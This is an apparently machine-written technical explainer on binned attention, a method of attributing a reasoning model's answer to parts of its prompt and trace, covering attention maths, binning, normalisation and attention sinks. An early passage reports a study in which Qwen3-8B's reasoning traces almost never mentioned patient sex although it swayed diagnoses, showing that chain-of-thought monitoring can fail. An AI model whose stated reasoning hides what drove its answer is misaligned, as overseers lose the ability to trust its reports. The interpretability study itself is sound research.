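# Binned attention as an attribution method for reasoning models

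## Attention weights, reasoning traces and attribution

Binned attention estimates which parts of a text a language model drew on when it produced an answer. Researchers use it on reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. The method relies on attention weights, which are numbers the model computes for pairs of positions in the text. Each weight sets how heavily the later position draws on the earlier one. The method divides the prompt and the trace into intervals, or bins, adds up the attention weight on each bin, and compares the totals. Attention weights are internal to the model, so the published evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

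Binned attention is meant to identify which stretch of the prompt or the reasoning, which can run to several thousand tokens, a model's answer depended on. Reading the trace is not enough to determine this. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave thyroid cases to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, and deleted single facts from the case notes to see how the diagnoses changed. In the cases where deleting the patient's sex made a clear difference and the model could not reach the diagnosis without a trace, sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but the traces almost never gave it as a reason.

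### Attention inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a residual stream, in which each position has a running sum, and every layer takes its input from that sum and adds its result to it.

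Multi-layer perceptrons and attention heads do the adding. Multi-layer perceptrons process what is already present at a position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and they are the only part of a standard transformer that does so. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that, within one pass through the model, any influence of one position on another therefore runs through attention. This is the basic reason to expect attention weights to contain information about what an answer depended on.

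A head is one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ the head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns these scores into weights:

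$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Exponentiating a set of scores and dividing each by their sum is the softmax function, and Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation, for all positions at once, as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

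Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of two vectors are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, as in the original model, undivided scores would typically be around 8 in size, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position.

The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

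For each query, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If a query has three positions available, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score then rises to 2, the first position's weight drops to 0.42, although its own score has not changed. A position's weight therefore depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Some of the total weight regularly goes to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain.

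The weights then determine a mixture. The head's result at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors,

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

and the head multiplies this result by one more learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of the operation are separable. Queries and keys settle where information comes from; the value and output matrices settle what information moves and in what form. A large weight on a token with a tiny value vector moves very little, and this is one source of a long dispute over whether attention weights explain anything.

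Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, a passage that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". A small set of heads attended from the final "Aunt" back to "Sally". The attention weights alone show this but not why, so the researchers decomposed the attention scores. Part of each score came from the query matching a feature in the key that represents names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead.

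Attention heads in the same model can put their weight on very different parts of the same text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked Phi-3.5-mini for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. While the model generated its answer, one head in layer 19 put high weight on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the answer. Heads in layers 6 and 25 put their weight on apparently unrelated parts of the report.

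### The layout of a reasoning model's context

A reasoning model's text has three parts in a fixed order: the prompt, the trace and the answer. *ThinkBrake* (2025), a paper on efficient reasoning, prints the templates for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which both use this layout. The user's problem comes first, often with an instruction to reason step by step. A marker then opens the model's turn, a pair of "think" tags encloses the reasoning, and the final answer follows the closing tag. A program can therefore locate the boundaries easily. A Qwen3 model can also answer without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template then supplies an empty, already closed think block, and the model responds directly after it.

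Reasoning traces are long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected one correct and one incorrect response from DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B to each of ten competition mathematics problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. The responses averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences.

The layout and the causal mask together determine which tokens can influence which. Prompt tokens can attend only to the prompt, trace tokens to the prompt and earlier parts of the trace, and answer tokens to everything before them. A line in the prompt can therefore influence the answer directly, if answer tokens attend to it, or indirectly, if it shapes what the model writes in the trace and answer tokens attend to that.

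### Attribution, direct effect and total effect

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the context influenced an output. The word "influenced" needs a definition, and the usual one is counterfactual: it concerns what would change if the text were different. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopt it outright. A set of tokens influences a model's output, in their usage, if removing those tokens would substantially affect what the model generates. They also give the name "thought attribution" to the case that matters here, in which the input is the query plus the model's own reasoning, the output is the final response, and the candidates for influence are pieces of the reasoning, such as sentences. For an input $X$, a response $Y$ and a single passage $s$, the effect of removal is the drop in log-probability

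$$\Delta(s) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s)$$

If deleting a sentence cuts the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is about 1.39.

Such a definition leaves open what "different" means and whether the reasoning trace changes along with the prompt. Deleting the statement that a patient is female removes that information, while changing it to "male" replaces it with other information, so the two edits can have different effects. After editing the prompt, an experimenter can keep the trace that the model wrote for the old prompt or have the model write a new one.

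*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the standard terms. The total effect of a cause is the difference in outcome that a controlled experiment measures when the cause is set to different values and everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the difference in outcome when the cause changes but everything between it and the outcome is held fixed. For a reasoning model, the later text can change when we measure a passage's total effect but is held fixed when we measure its direct effect.

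In the thyroid cases of Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex had a much smaller direct effect on the diagnosis than total effect. To measure the total effect, they sampled traces with and without the patient's sex in the prompt and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis. To measure the direct effect, they took traces written without that information and found the earliest point in each after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the patient's sex into the prompt, kept the trace unchanged, and measured the new probability of the diagnosis. The average direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for another attribute, a note in the record about a query on thyroxine. Most of the influence in both cases ran through the trace. A sum of the attention from the answer tokens to the line about the patient's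 sex could at best reflect the small direct part.

A step can also have a direct effect when its total effect is zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) constructs a toy chain in which an early retrieval step affects the outcome along two routes of equal weight, one direct and one through a later step. In about one run in ten, random noise reverses the sign of the second route's effect, so the two effects cancel and the total is exactly zero, although the direct effect is 0.25.

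Researchers measure these effects with three kinds of intervention:

- Ablation removes or disables a part of the input or of the model and measures the change in output.
- Resampling regenerates the trace from a chosen sentence many times and compares the answers that result.
- Attention suppression leaves the text in place, blocks later tokens from attending to one passage, and measures the change in the model's predictions.

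Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, because everything after it can change. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations at each sentence and discard replacement sentences that mean much the same as the original, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the original mattered. Suppression is meant to measure the direct effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also targets the direct effect, by deleting one unit of the prompt or trace at a time and recomputing the probability of the remaining text as the model originally wrote it.

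"Direct" does not mean quite the same thing in all of these experiments. When Wei and colleagues delete a sentence, the wording of the later trace stays fixed, but the model's internal vectors for that wording change, and the change can pass from one trace token to the next before it reaches the answer. Suppression also allows this. Bürger and colleagues froze the trace's internal vectors as well as its wording, which prevents changes from passing through the trace, so the effect they measured is narrower.

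The main argument for using attention instead is that it takes less compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a response of 144 sentences requires 14,400 partial traces. Deleting one unit at a time takes far less compute because it needs no new text, but it still requires one pass through the model for every unit. Attention weights are already computed when the model generates the answer, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Binned attention uses them as a proxy for a counterfactual quantity that they do not measure.

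### Why a token-level map is unreadable

A reasoning trace produces too many attention weights to inspect. The causal mask leaves $n(n+1)/2$ query-key pairs in a sequence of $n$ tokens, so a single head has 8,002,000 weights for a trace of 4,000 tokens. At one pixel per weight, one head would nearly fill a 4K screen.

A model may have more than a thousand attention heads. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the dimensions of the Qwen3 family, whose models use grouped-query attention, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each has its own queries and therefore its own weights, so the relevant count is the number of query heads. Newer hybrid designs have fewer heads whose weights can be read. *Look at Where You Think* (2026), a study of a model that reasons about images, uses Qwen3.5-4B, in which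 only eight layers use full attention. The other layers compress the context into a fixed-size state, so they have no separate weight for each earlier token.

| Model | Layers with full attention | Query heads per layer | Heads in total | Weights for a 4,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | 9.2 billion |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 12.8 billion |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 32.8 billion |
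| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 16 | 128 | 1.0 billion |

Most weights in a token-level attention map would mean little to a reader, since a token is often a digit, a comma or part of a word. Sentences are closer to the size of a step in an argument, and there are far fewer of them. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs of distinct sentences per head.

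## Dividing the context into bins and adding up attention

For one query in one head, a bin's total is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. But an answer has many tokens and a model has many heads, and researchers combine the totals across them in different ways, which can change the result.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the query window, meaning the positions whose outgoing attention counts.
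2. Choose the bins, and decide which tokens to leave out.
3. Extract the attention weights from each position in the query window to every token it can attend to.
4. Add up or average the weights within each bin.
5. Combine the results over queries, heads and layers.
6. Normalise, to correct for the tokens left out and for differences in length.
7. Average over traces.

The right query window depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Tracing Thought Processes in Large Language Models*, a student project by Wang, Medhat and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, uses a single token, the final answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) averages over every token in the answer segment, which for a reasoning model is usually a self-contained response and not just a number. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) measures each of the first 32 answer tokens separately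 to show any change in attention as the answer begins.

The vector at one position predicts the token at the next, so the attention that helped produce a token belongs to the position before it. A window that starts at the first answer token therefore misses the attention that helped produce that token. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of models that count items in a long prompt, accordingly measures attention at the token immediately before each item the model lists in its trace.

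### Sums, means and uniform ratios

Let $A^h_{ij}$ be the attention weight from query $i$ to key $j$ in head $h$, let $Q$ be the query window, and let $B$ be a bin. The attention share of the bin, averaged over the query window, is

$$S_h(B) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in B} A^h_{ij}$$

If the bins cover the whole context without overlapping, their shares add up to one, because each query's attention weights add up to one. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use bins of this kind for models that drive cars and control robots. They split the context into image tokens, prompt tokens and tokens the model has already generated, and average each group's share over all layers and heads.

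Many researchers leave out the first token, which is usually an attention sink. The remaining shares then add up to less than one. If $C$ is the set of tokens that still count, dividing by their total restores the sum:

$$\tilde S_h(B) = \frac{S_h(B)}{S_h(C)}$$

Per-token attention is this share divided by the number of tokens in the bin, $\tilde S_h(B)/|B|$. The uniform ratio compares the share with what the bin would get if every counted token received equal weight:

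$$U_h(B) = \frac{\tilde S_h(B)}{|B|/|C|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the bin gets exactly its proportional share.

Adding up attention gives longer bins larger totals. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt and a 4,000-token trace, the trace gets 98% of it because it is longer. Zhang and colleagues found heads close to this in the early layers of their models. One head in the first layer of a distilled Llama model spread its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions, so the long reasoning segment got a large total.

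Taking the mean removes the advantage of longer bins, but it also removes information about how much attention each bin received in total. A two-token bin with 1% of the attention has a higher mean than a 200-token passage with 60%. The sum measures how much of the head's attention went to a bin, while the mean measures how much went to the bin's average token. Reporting only one can easily mislead readers when the bins differ greatly in length.

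The uniform ratio is per-token attention multiplied by the number of counted tokens, so within one context both measures rank the bins in the same order. The uniform ratio is more useful for comparing contexts of different lengths. If a head attends evenly and the number of counted tokens doubles, per-token attention halves but the uniform ratio stays at 1.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026), which studies the effect of adding random vectors to a prompt, gives an exact formula that connects these quantities to the attention scores. For a bin of $L$ tokens and $n$ other counted tokens, the share is

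$$w = \frac{L}{L + n e^{g}}$$

Here $g$ is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score outside the bin minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score inside it. When the two averages are equal, $g$ is zero and $w$ is the uniform share, $L/(L+n)$. If a bin has 200 of 1,000 counted tokens and its average exponentiated score is twice that of the rest, its share is $200/(200 + 800/2)$, or 0.33, and its uniform ratio is 1.67. The ratio is less than 2 because it compares the bin's average with the average over all counted tokens, including the bin's own.

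This also limits how high the uniform ratio can go. A bin with a fifth of the counted tokens cannot have a ratio above 5, even if it gets all the attention, but a bin with a hundredth of them can reach 100. When bins differ in length, the highest ratios will therefore tend to belong to the short ones.

Some researchers use pre-softmax scores instead of attention weights. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) does this to measure attention from the answer to important passages in the trace. A passage's score, unlike its weight, does not fall when another passage's score rises. But scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so they cannot be read as shares of attention.

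### Where to cut

Equal-width intervals are the simplest bins. Wang and colleagues divide the trace into consecutive windows of a fixed number of tokens, with any remainder forming a shorter last window, and take the mean attention from the final answer token to each window. Apart from the last window, summing the attention would rank the bins in the same order. Because the boundaries depend only on token count, they often fall in the middle of a sentence. Equal widths also make it hard to average over traces of different lengths. With 200-token windows, the fifth window is the end of a 1,000-token trace but an early part of an 8,000-token one.

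Dividing each trace by fractions of its length solves the second problem. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each trace token a position between 0 and 1, so that the beginnings and ends of all traces line up. One of their measures adds up the attention on the first 5% and the last 5% of the trace. An even spread would put 5% of the attention in each of these bins, and the target is 8%, a uniform ratio of 1.6. However, the number of tokens in a bin now depends on the length of the trace, so 5% is 50 tokens in a 1,000-token trace and 500 in a 10,000-token trace. The same bin can also cover different stages of the reasoning in different traces. A model may reach its answer halfway through one trace and spend the rest checking it, but reach its answer in the last line of another.

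Sentences follow the structure of the text more closely. Bogdan and colleagues prefer them to paragraphs because paragraphs are more likely to mix several reasoning steps. For each head, they average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences, giving a matrix with one row and one column per sentence. Because they use means, a long sentence doesn't get a higher score just for its length. They then average each column over sentences at least four places later, to leave out the strong attention between neighbours. They use these column averages to find receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

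Labelled segments suit questions about particular content. Zhang and colleagues use six: the initial token, the query with its instructions, the opening think tag, the reasoning, the closing tag and the answer. Chen and colleagues also need labels that depend on meaning, so they have other language models mark parts of the solution as good (such as correct intermediate steps) or bad (such as wrong calculations). They acknowledge that this adds noise, since attention to a mislabelled part is added to the wrong total. Labelling can also restrict the sample. Models list items in various formats, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* includes only the items its parser could identify.

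### Distance back from the query

All of these bins stay in one place in the text, but bins can instead move with the query, so that one always contains the previous token, another the tokens two to eight places back, and so on. Oskin (2026) gives the most detailed accounting of this kind in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. He ran Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model with 1,024 heads, on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For 102,400 queries, he sorted each head's attention into twelve operations. Some depend only on the token's distance from the query, while others depend on what the token is, such as an earlier occurrence of the current word or a matching quotation mark.

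He first removed the tokens he counted as sinks, which held 59.8% of all attention. The table shows how the rest was divided, with the smaller operations grouped together. The remainder is distant function words, such as articles, which fit none of the twelve operations.

| Where the attention falls | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
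| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

Just over half of the non-sink attention falls within 64 tokens of the query. Sums and means differ widely here too. The 48 tokens from 17 to 64 back get more attention in total than the previous token does, but they average about 0.26% each, compared with 8.1% for the previous token.

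These shares were measured on novels with Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model, so they may not carry over exactly to reasoning traces. If the general pattern does, an answer token more than 64 tokens into the answer would put about half of its non-sink attention on the answer itself, and bins covering only the prompt and trace would leave that half out. The averages in Zhang and colleagues fit this, since answer tokens attended more to the answer than to the reasoning.

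Oskin's rule for removing sinks would be risky to copy. It excludes the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a window. In a reasoning model's context, a short mathematics question could fit within the first 64 tokens. The 5% limit could also remove a number or a conclusion that the answer relied on.

Distance bins can also serve as a baseline. For repeated phrases, Oskin divides the attention on a token by the head's average attention at the same distance, so a value of 1 means no preference beyond distance. If the current token has occurred before, the token that followed the earlier occurrence gets 1.71 times this baseline, on average over all heads. If the last two tokens match an earlier pair, the ratio is 3.80. A ratio to uniform attention could not separate this preference from the general preference for nearby text.

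### Combining heads: a worked example

Sums and averages can be taken in any order with the same result, as long as every item has the same weight. Zhang and colleagues average over answer tokens, then add up within segments, then average over layers and heads, but they would get the same figures if they averaged over heads first. Normalising before averaging over heads can give a different result from normalising afterwards, because the total it divides by varies from head to head.

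For example, a 1,000-token context could consist of a first token, a prompt of 199 tokens, and a trace divided into four quarters of 200 tokens each. Two heads attend to it as follows.

| Bin | Head A | Head A without first token | Uniform ratio, head A | Head B | Head B without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | – | – | 0.10 | – |
| Prompt | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
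| First quarter | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Second quarter | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Third quarter | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Head A puts 0.60 of its attention on the first token. Excluding that token leaves 0.40, and dividing the other shares by 0.40 makes them add up to one. The last quarter of the trace goes from a fifth of the raw attention to half of the rescaled attention. Each trace quarter contains about a fifth of the 999 counted tokens, so the last quarter's uniform ratio is about 2.5. The prompt's ratio is about 1. Head B attends mostly to the prompt and spreads the rest evenly across the four quarters.

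If a researcher normalises each head and then averages the two, the prompt's share is the average of 0.20 and 0.80, which is 0.50. If the researcher averages first, the prompt has 0.40 of the raw attention and all counted tokens together have 0.65, so the prompt's share after normalising is about 0.62.

The last quarter changes even more. Its share is 0.275 if normalising comes first and about 0.19 if averaging comes first, which gives uniform ratios of about 1.4 and 0.9. Depending on the order, researchers using the same weights would report that the two heads attend to the end of the trace either more than uniform attention would or slightly less.

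The two orders give the heads different weights. With $H$ heads, normalising first produces a plain average, and averaging first produces one in which each head counts in proportion to $m_h = S_h(C)$, the attention it puts on the counted tokens:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \tilde S_h(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_h m_h\,\tilde S_h(B)}{\sum_h m_h}$$

In the example, $m_h$ is 0.40 for head A and 0.90 for head B, so averaging first gives head B 69% of the influence.

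Neither order is always better. Normalising first gives full weight to a head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token, even if the remaining 1% is close to noise. This is not rare. Oskin found that a quarter of the heads in Mistral-7B put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for more than 22.6% of queries. Averaging first gives such heads little weight, but it can also hide a specialised head that puts its small remaining share of attention on one important sentence. If the two orders lead to different conclusions, a study should report both.

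The same choice arises for queries. Chen and colleagues rescale each answer token's attention to add up to one over the trace, so a token with 2% of its attention on the trace counts as much as one with 60%. The choice arises again when researchers average over traces. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* divides the attention on each item by the attention on all items, then averages within each random seed before averaging across seeds, so that a seed with many usable items does not outweigh one with few.

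Studies often select particular layers instead of averaging over all of them. Wang and colleagues use only the last layer, Chen and colleagues use middle-to-late layers, and Zhang and colleagues report both an average over all layers and a separate value for every head. For Gemma, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* includes only the layers that can attend to the whole context. Two studies that average over different layers measure different things, even if they use identical bins.

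### Too few bins and too many

A wide bin can have a low ratio even when it contains a short passage that receives a lot of attention. In the worked example, head A's uniform ratio for the third quarter of the trace is 0.75. If one 20-token sentence in that quarter received 0.10 of the head's normalised attention, that sentence's ratio would be 5, and the ratio for the other 180 tokens would be 0.28.

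A single summary number can hide even more. Chen and colleagues calculate a centroid, which is the average position of an answer token's attention within the trace:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j \tilde P_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the position of trace token $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tilde P_{ij}$ is the rescaled attention weight. If the attention in each quarter centres on its midpoint, the centroid of head A is about 0.70, which correctly indicates that most of the attention falls late in the trace. However, a head that splits its attention equally between the two ends of the trace has the same centroid, 0.5, as a head that spreads it evenly. The centroid works well for tracking how attention moves as the answer proceeds, but bins are also needed to show how the attention is distributed.

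The number of bins also affects whether a head seems specialised. With twelve operations, Oskin classed only one of the 1,024 heads as nearly pure and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the top operation received 23% of non-sink attention. When he merged the operations into four families, using the same weights, he classed 191 heads as nearly pure local heads.

Very narrow bins contain only a few tokens each, so their totals depend on details of wording and punctuation that vary from one trace to the next. If a boundary cuts through an important sentence, the attention to it is split between two bins, and neither may stand out. More bins also mean more comparisons, and some bins will look unusual by chance.

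Narrow query windows create the same difficulty. *Echoes as Anchors* compares correct and incorrect responses at 32 answer positions. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one or two positions would show a difference by chance even if there were no real differences. The paper reports differences at 10 positions for one segment and 22 for another, well above that number, although neighbouring positions are not independent tests. Researchers can guard against both problems by repeating the analysis with wider, narrower and shifted bins, and relying only on patterns that remain.

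### Extracting the weights

Most models run on attention programs that never store the full matrix of attention weights. FlashAttention, the best known, processes queries and keys in blocks and builds up each head's result step by step (*Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search*, 2026). For every query it keeps one number, the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

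Researchers therefore usually save what the model generated and pass it through the model again, using slower code that returns the attention weights. This second pass processes the whole text at once, but the causal mask still applies, so the weights match those from generation apart from small rounding differences. Saving the token IDs is safer than saving the text, because a tokenizer may split the text into different tokens from the ones the model generated.

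The second pass can need a lot of memory, because the memory for each head's attention matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens. At two bytes per weight, the matrix for one head takes 32 MB for 4,000 tokens, and all the heads of Qwen3-8B together take about 37 GB. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 20 GB for one head at 100,000 tokens. It gives a total of 3.84 TB for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 8 heads, but 272 heads at 20 GB each come to 5.44 TB.

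Binned attention can avoid most of this cost, because it needs only the rows for the query window. With 200 answer tokens as queries and a context of 100,000 tokens, one head requires 40 MB. A program can add these weights into bins and discard them before it moves on to the next layer. The number that FlashAttention keeps for each query makes larger windows possible too. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score and $\lambda_i$ is that number, then

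$$A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - \lambda_i)$$

A program can recompute the attention weights one block at a time, add them to running totals and discard them. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) adapts FlashAttention in this way to return the exact sum of the weights on each key. The memory for these sums grows linearly with the length of the context, but the computing time still grows quadratically if every token is a query.

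Rosser and colleagues reduce both time and memory by searching for the strongest connections and discarding the rest. Their method, Stream, divides the queries and the keys into blocks, for example of 32 tokens to approximate a sentence or 128 to approximate a paragraph. For each block of queries it works as follows:

1. Split the context into $k$ equal stretches.
2. Cut each stretch in half.
3. Score each half by the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the first block of that half.
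4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until each remaining stretch is a single block.

A further search finds the smallest $k$ at which the pruned model still generates the same next two tokens as the original. The method leaves the first three layers unpruned because attention there is less concentrated. On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a small distilled DeepSeek model, it removed 97–99% of the connections between queries and keys, and peaks of attention on particular blocks remained visible. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the context length.

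Stream, though, identifies the highest-scoring blocks for each query block and does not produce attention shares. A long passage that receives a little attention on every token can therefore disappear completely, although its total may be large. The search can also miss a strong block because it evaluates each stretch by its first block alone. Matching two tokens is also a modest requirement, although Rosser and colleagues report that once the pruned model met it, the model usually reproduced the whole output.

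Stream keeps the same number of blocks for every query block, which is a more serious problem for studying answers. Later queries have more earlier text to choose from, so the method discards a larger share of their attention. Rosser and colleagues blame this for failures in a test where a model had to retrieve a fact from near the end of contexts longer than 8,000 tokens. In a reasoning model the last queries are the answer tokens, so Stream prunes most heavily the attention that binned attention is usually used to measure.

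## How position, length and architecture distort the totals

A bin's attention share can change even when its text matters as much as before. The share also depends on the rest of the context, on the bin's distance from the query, and on how the model's layers work. Corrections exist for each effect, but most remove only part of the distortion.

### Attention sinks

Sinks often receive most of the attention, and their share varies between layers. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the tokens he counted as sinks received 84% of the attention in layer 2, but 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. In raw shares, attention to the rest of the text therefore looks about four times as strong in layer 13 as in layer 2. Once he excluded the sinks, the distribution of the remaining attention hardly varied with depth. In every group of layers, 48–57% of it went to the query's own token and the 64 tokens before it.

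Sinks form partly because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. If no earlier token is useful, the head can put its weight on a token that adds very little to its output. The first token works well for this because every query can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the attention scores are still high.

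*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a special token that many models place before the text. In the paper's example, that token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing by default.

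They argue that models need sinks because attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, and too much mixing over many layers and a long text would make the vectors hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the model's internal vectors changed much more if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found that sinks barely formed at 128 tokens and were much stronger at longer lengths. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists several other explanations and treats most of them as compatible.

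The sink dominates a larger share of heads in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B put, on average, at least 80% of their attention on the first token. The share was 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They write in their introduction that almost 80% of the 405B model's attention goes to this token, but the 78% is a share of heads, so it guarantees only that the token gets at least 63% of the attention, averaged over heads.

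Excluding sinks and rescaling the other shares corrects for differences in the sink's share, as long as the other tokens keep their proportions. Researchers should leave the sink token in the model's input and exclude it after computing the weights. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence token from the input of models trained with it always present, the sink disappeared, but the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

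Deciding which other tokens to exclude is harder. Su and colleagues report that strong delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks. Oskin found that in layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the first newline's internal vector was 712 times as long as the median token's, while the vectors of the second, third and tenth newlines were of ordinary length. His rule of excluding all newlines therefore removes many tokens that show no sign of being sinks. A reasoning model's think tags are also delimiters, so a bin could get a large total just because it contains one.

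Checking the length of the value vector helps to separate sinks from important tokens, since a sink's is usually short.

### Gates and learned sinks

Some recent models have less need for sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, add a gate that scales a head's result after the softmax:

$$r'_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot r_i$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. In their models, gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design.

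Gating creates a new problem for binned attention. In an ordinary model, an inactive head tends to put its weight on a sink, which researchers then exclude. In a gated model, it can leave that weight on real text, and its attention still sums to one. For example, two heads with gates of 0.9 and 0.05 may both put 40% of their attention on the prompt, but the first lets through 18 times as much of its result.

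When each head has a single gate value, multiplying the attention weights by that value before adding them up corrects for this. But the most effective version in Qiu and colleagues' experiments has a separate gate for every entry of the head's output, so no single multiplier is exact, and an average gate is only a rough substitute.

OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, use a learned sink instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned bias in the softmax denominator. With $z_{ij}$ as the scaled score and $s$ as the learned number for a head, the weights are

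$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{e^s + \sum_{l \le i}\exp(z_{il})}$$

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the extra term does not depend on the input. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the learned sink's share without rescaling the others, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. Raw shares from these models are therefore comparable with shares from an ordinary transformer only after researchers divide them by the total on the counted tokens.

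The first token still needs excluding. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers, despite also having a learned sink. The paper tentatively suggests that the model still uses the first token to add a roughly constant amount to each position because the learned sink has no value vector.

### Dilution in long contexts

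Adding text to a context reduces the share of the text already there. Suppose that all $n$ tokens available to a query have the same score $z$. Each then receives

$$\frac{e^z}{n e^z} = \frac{1}{n}$$

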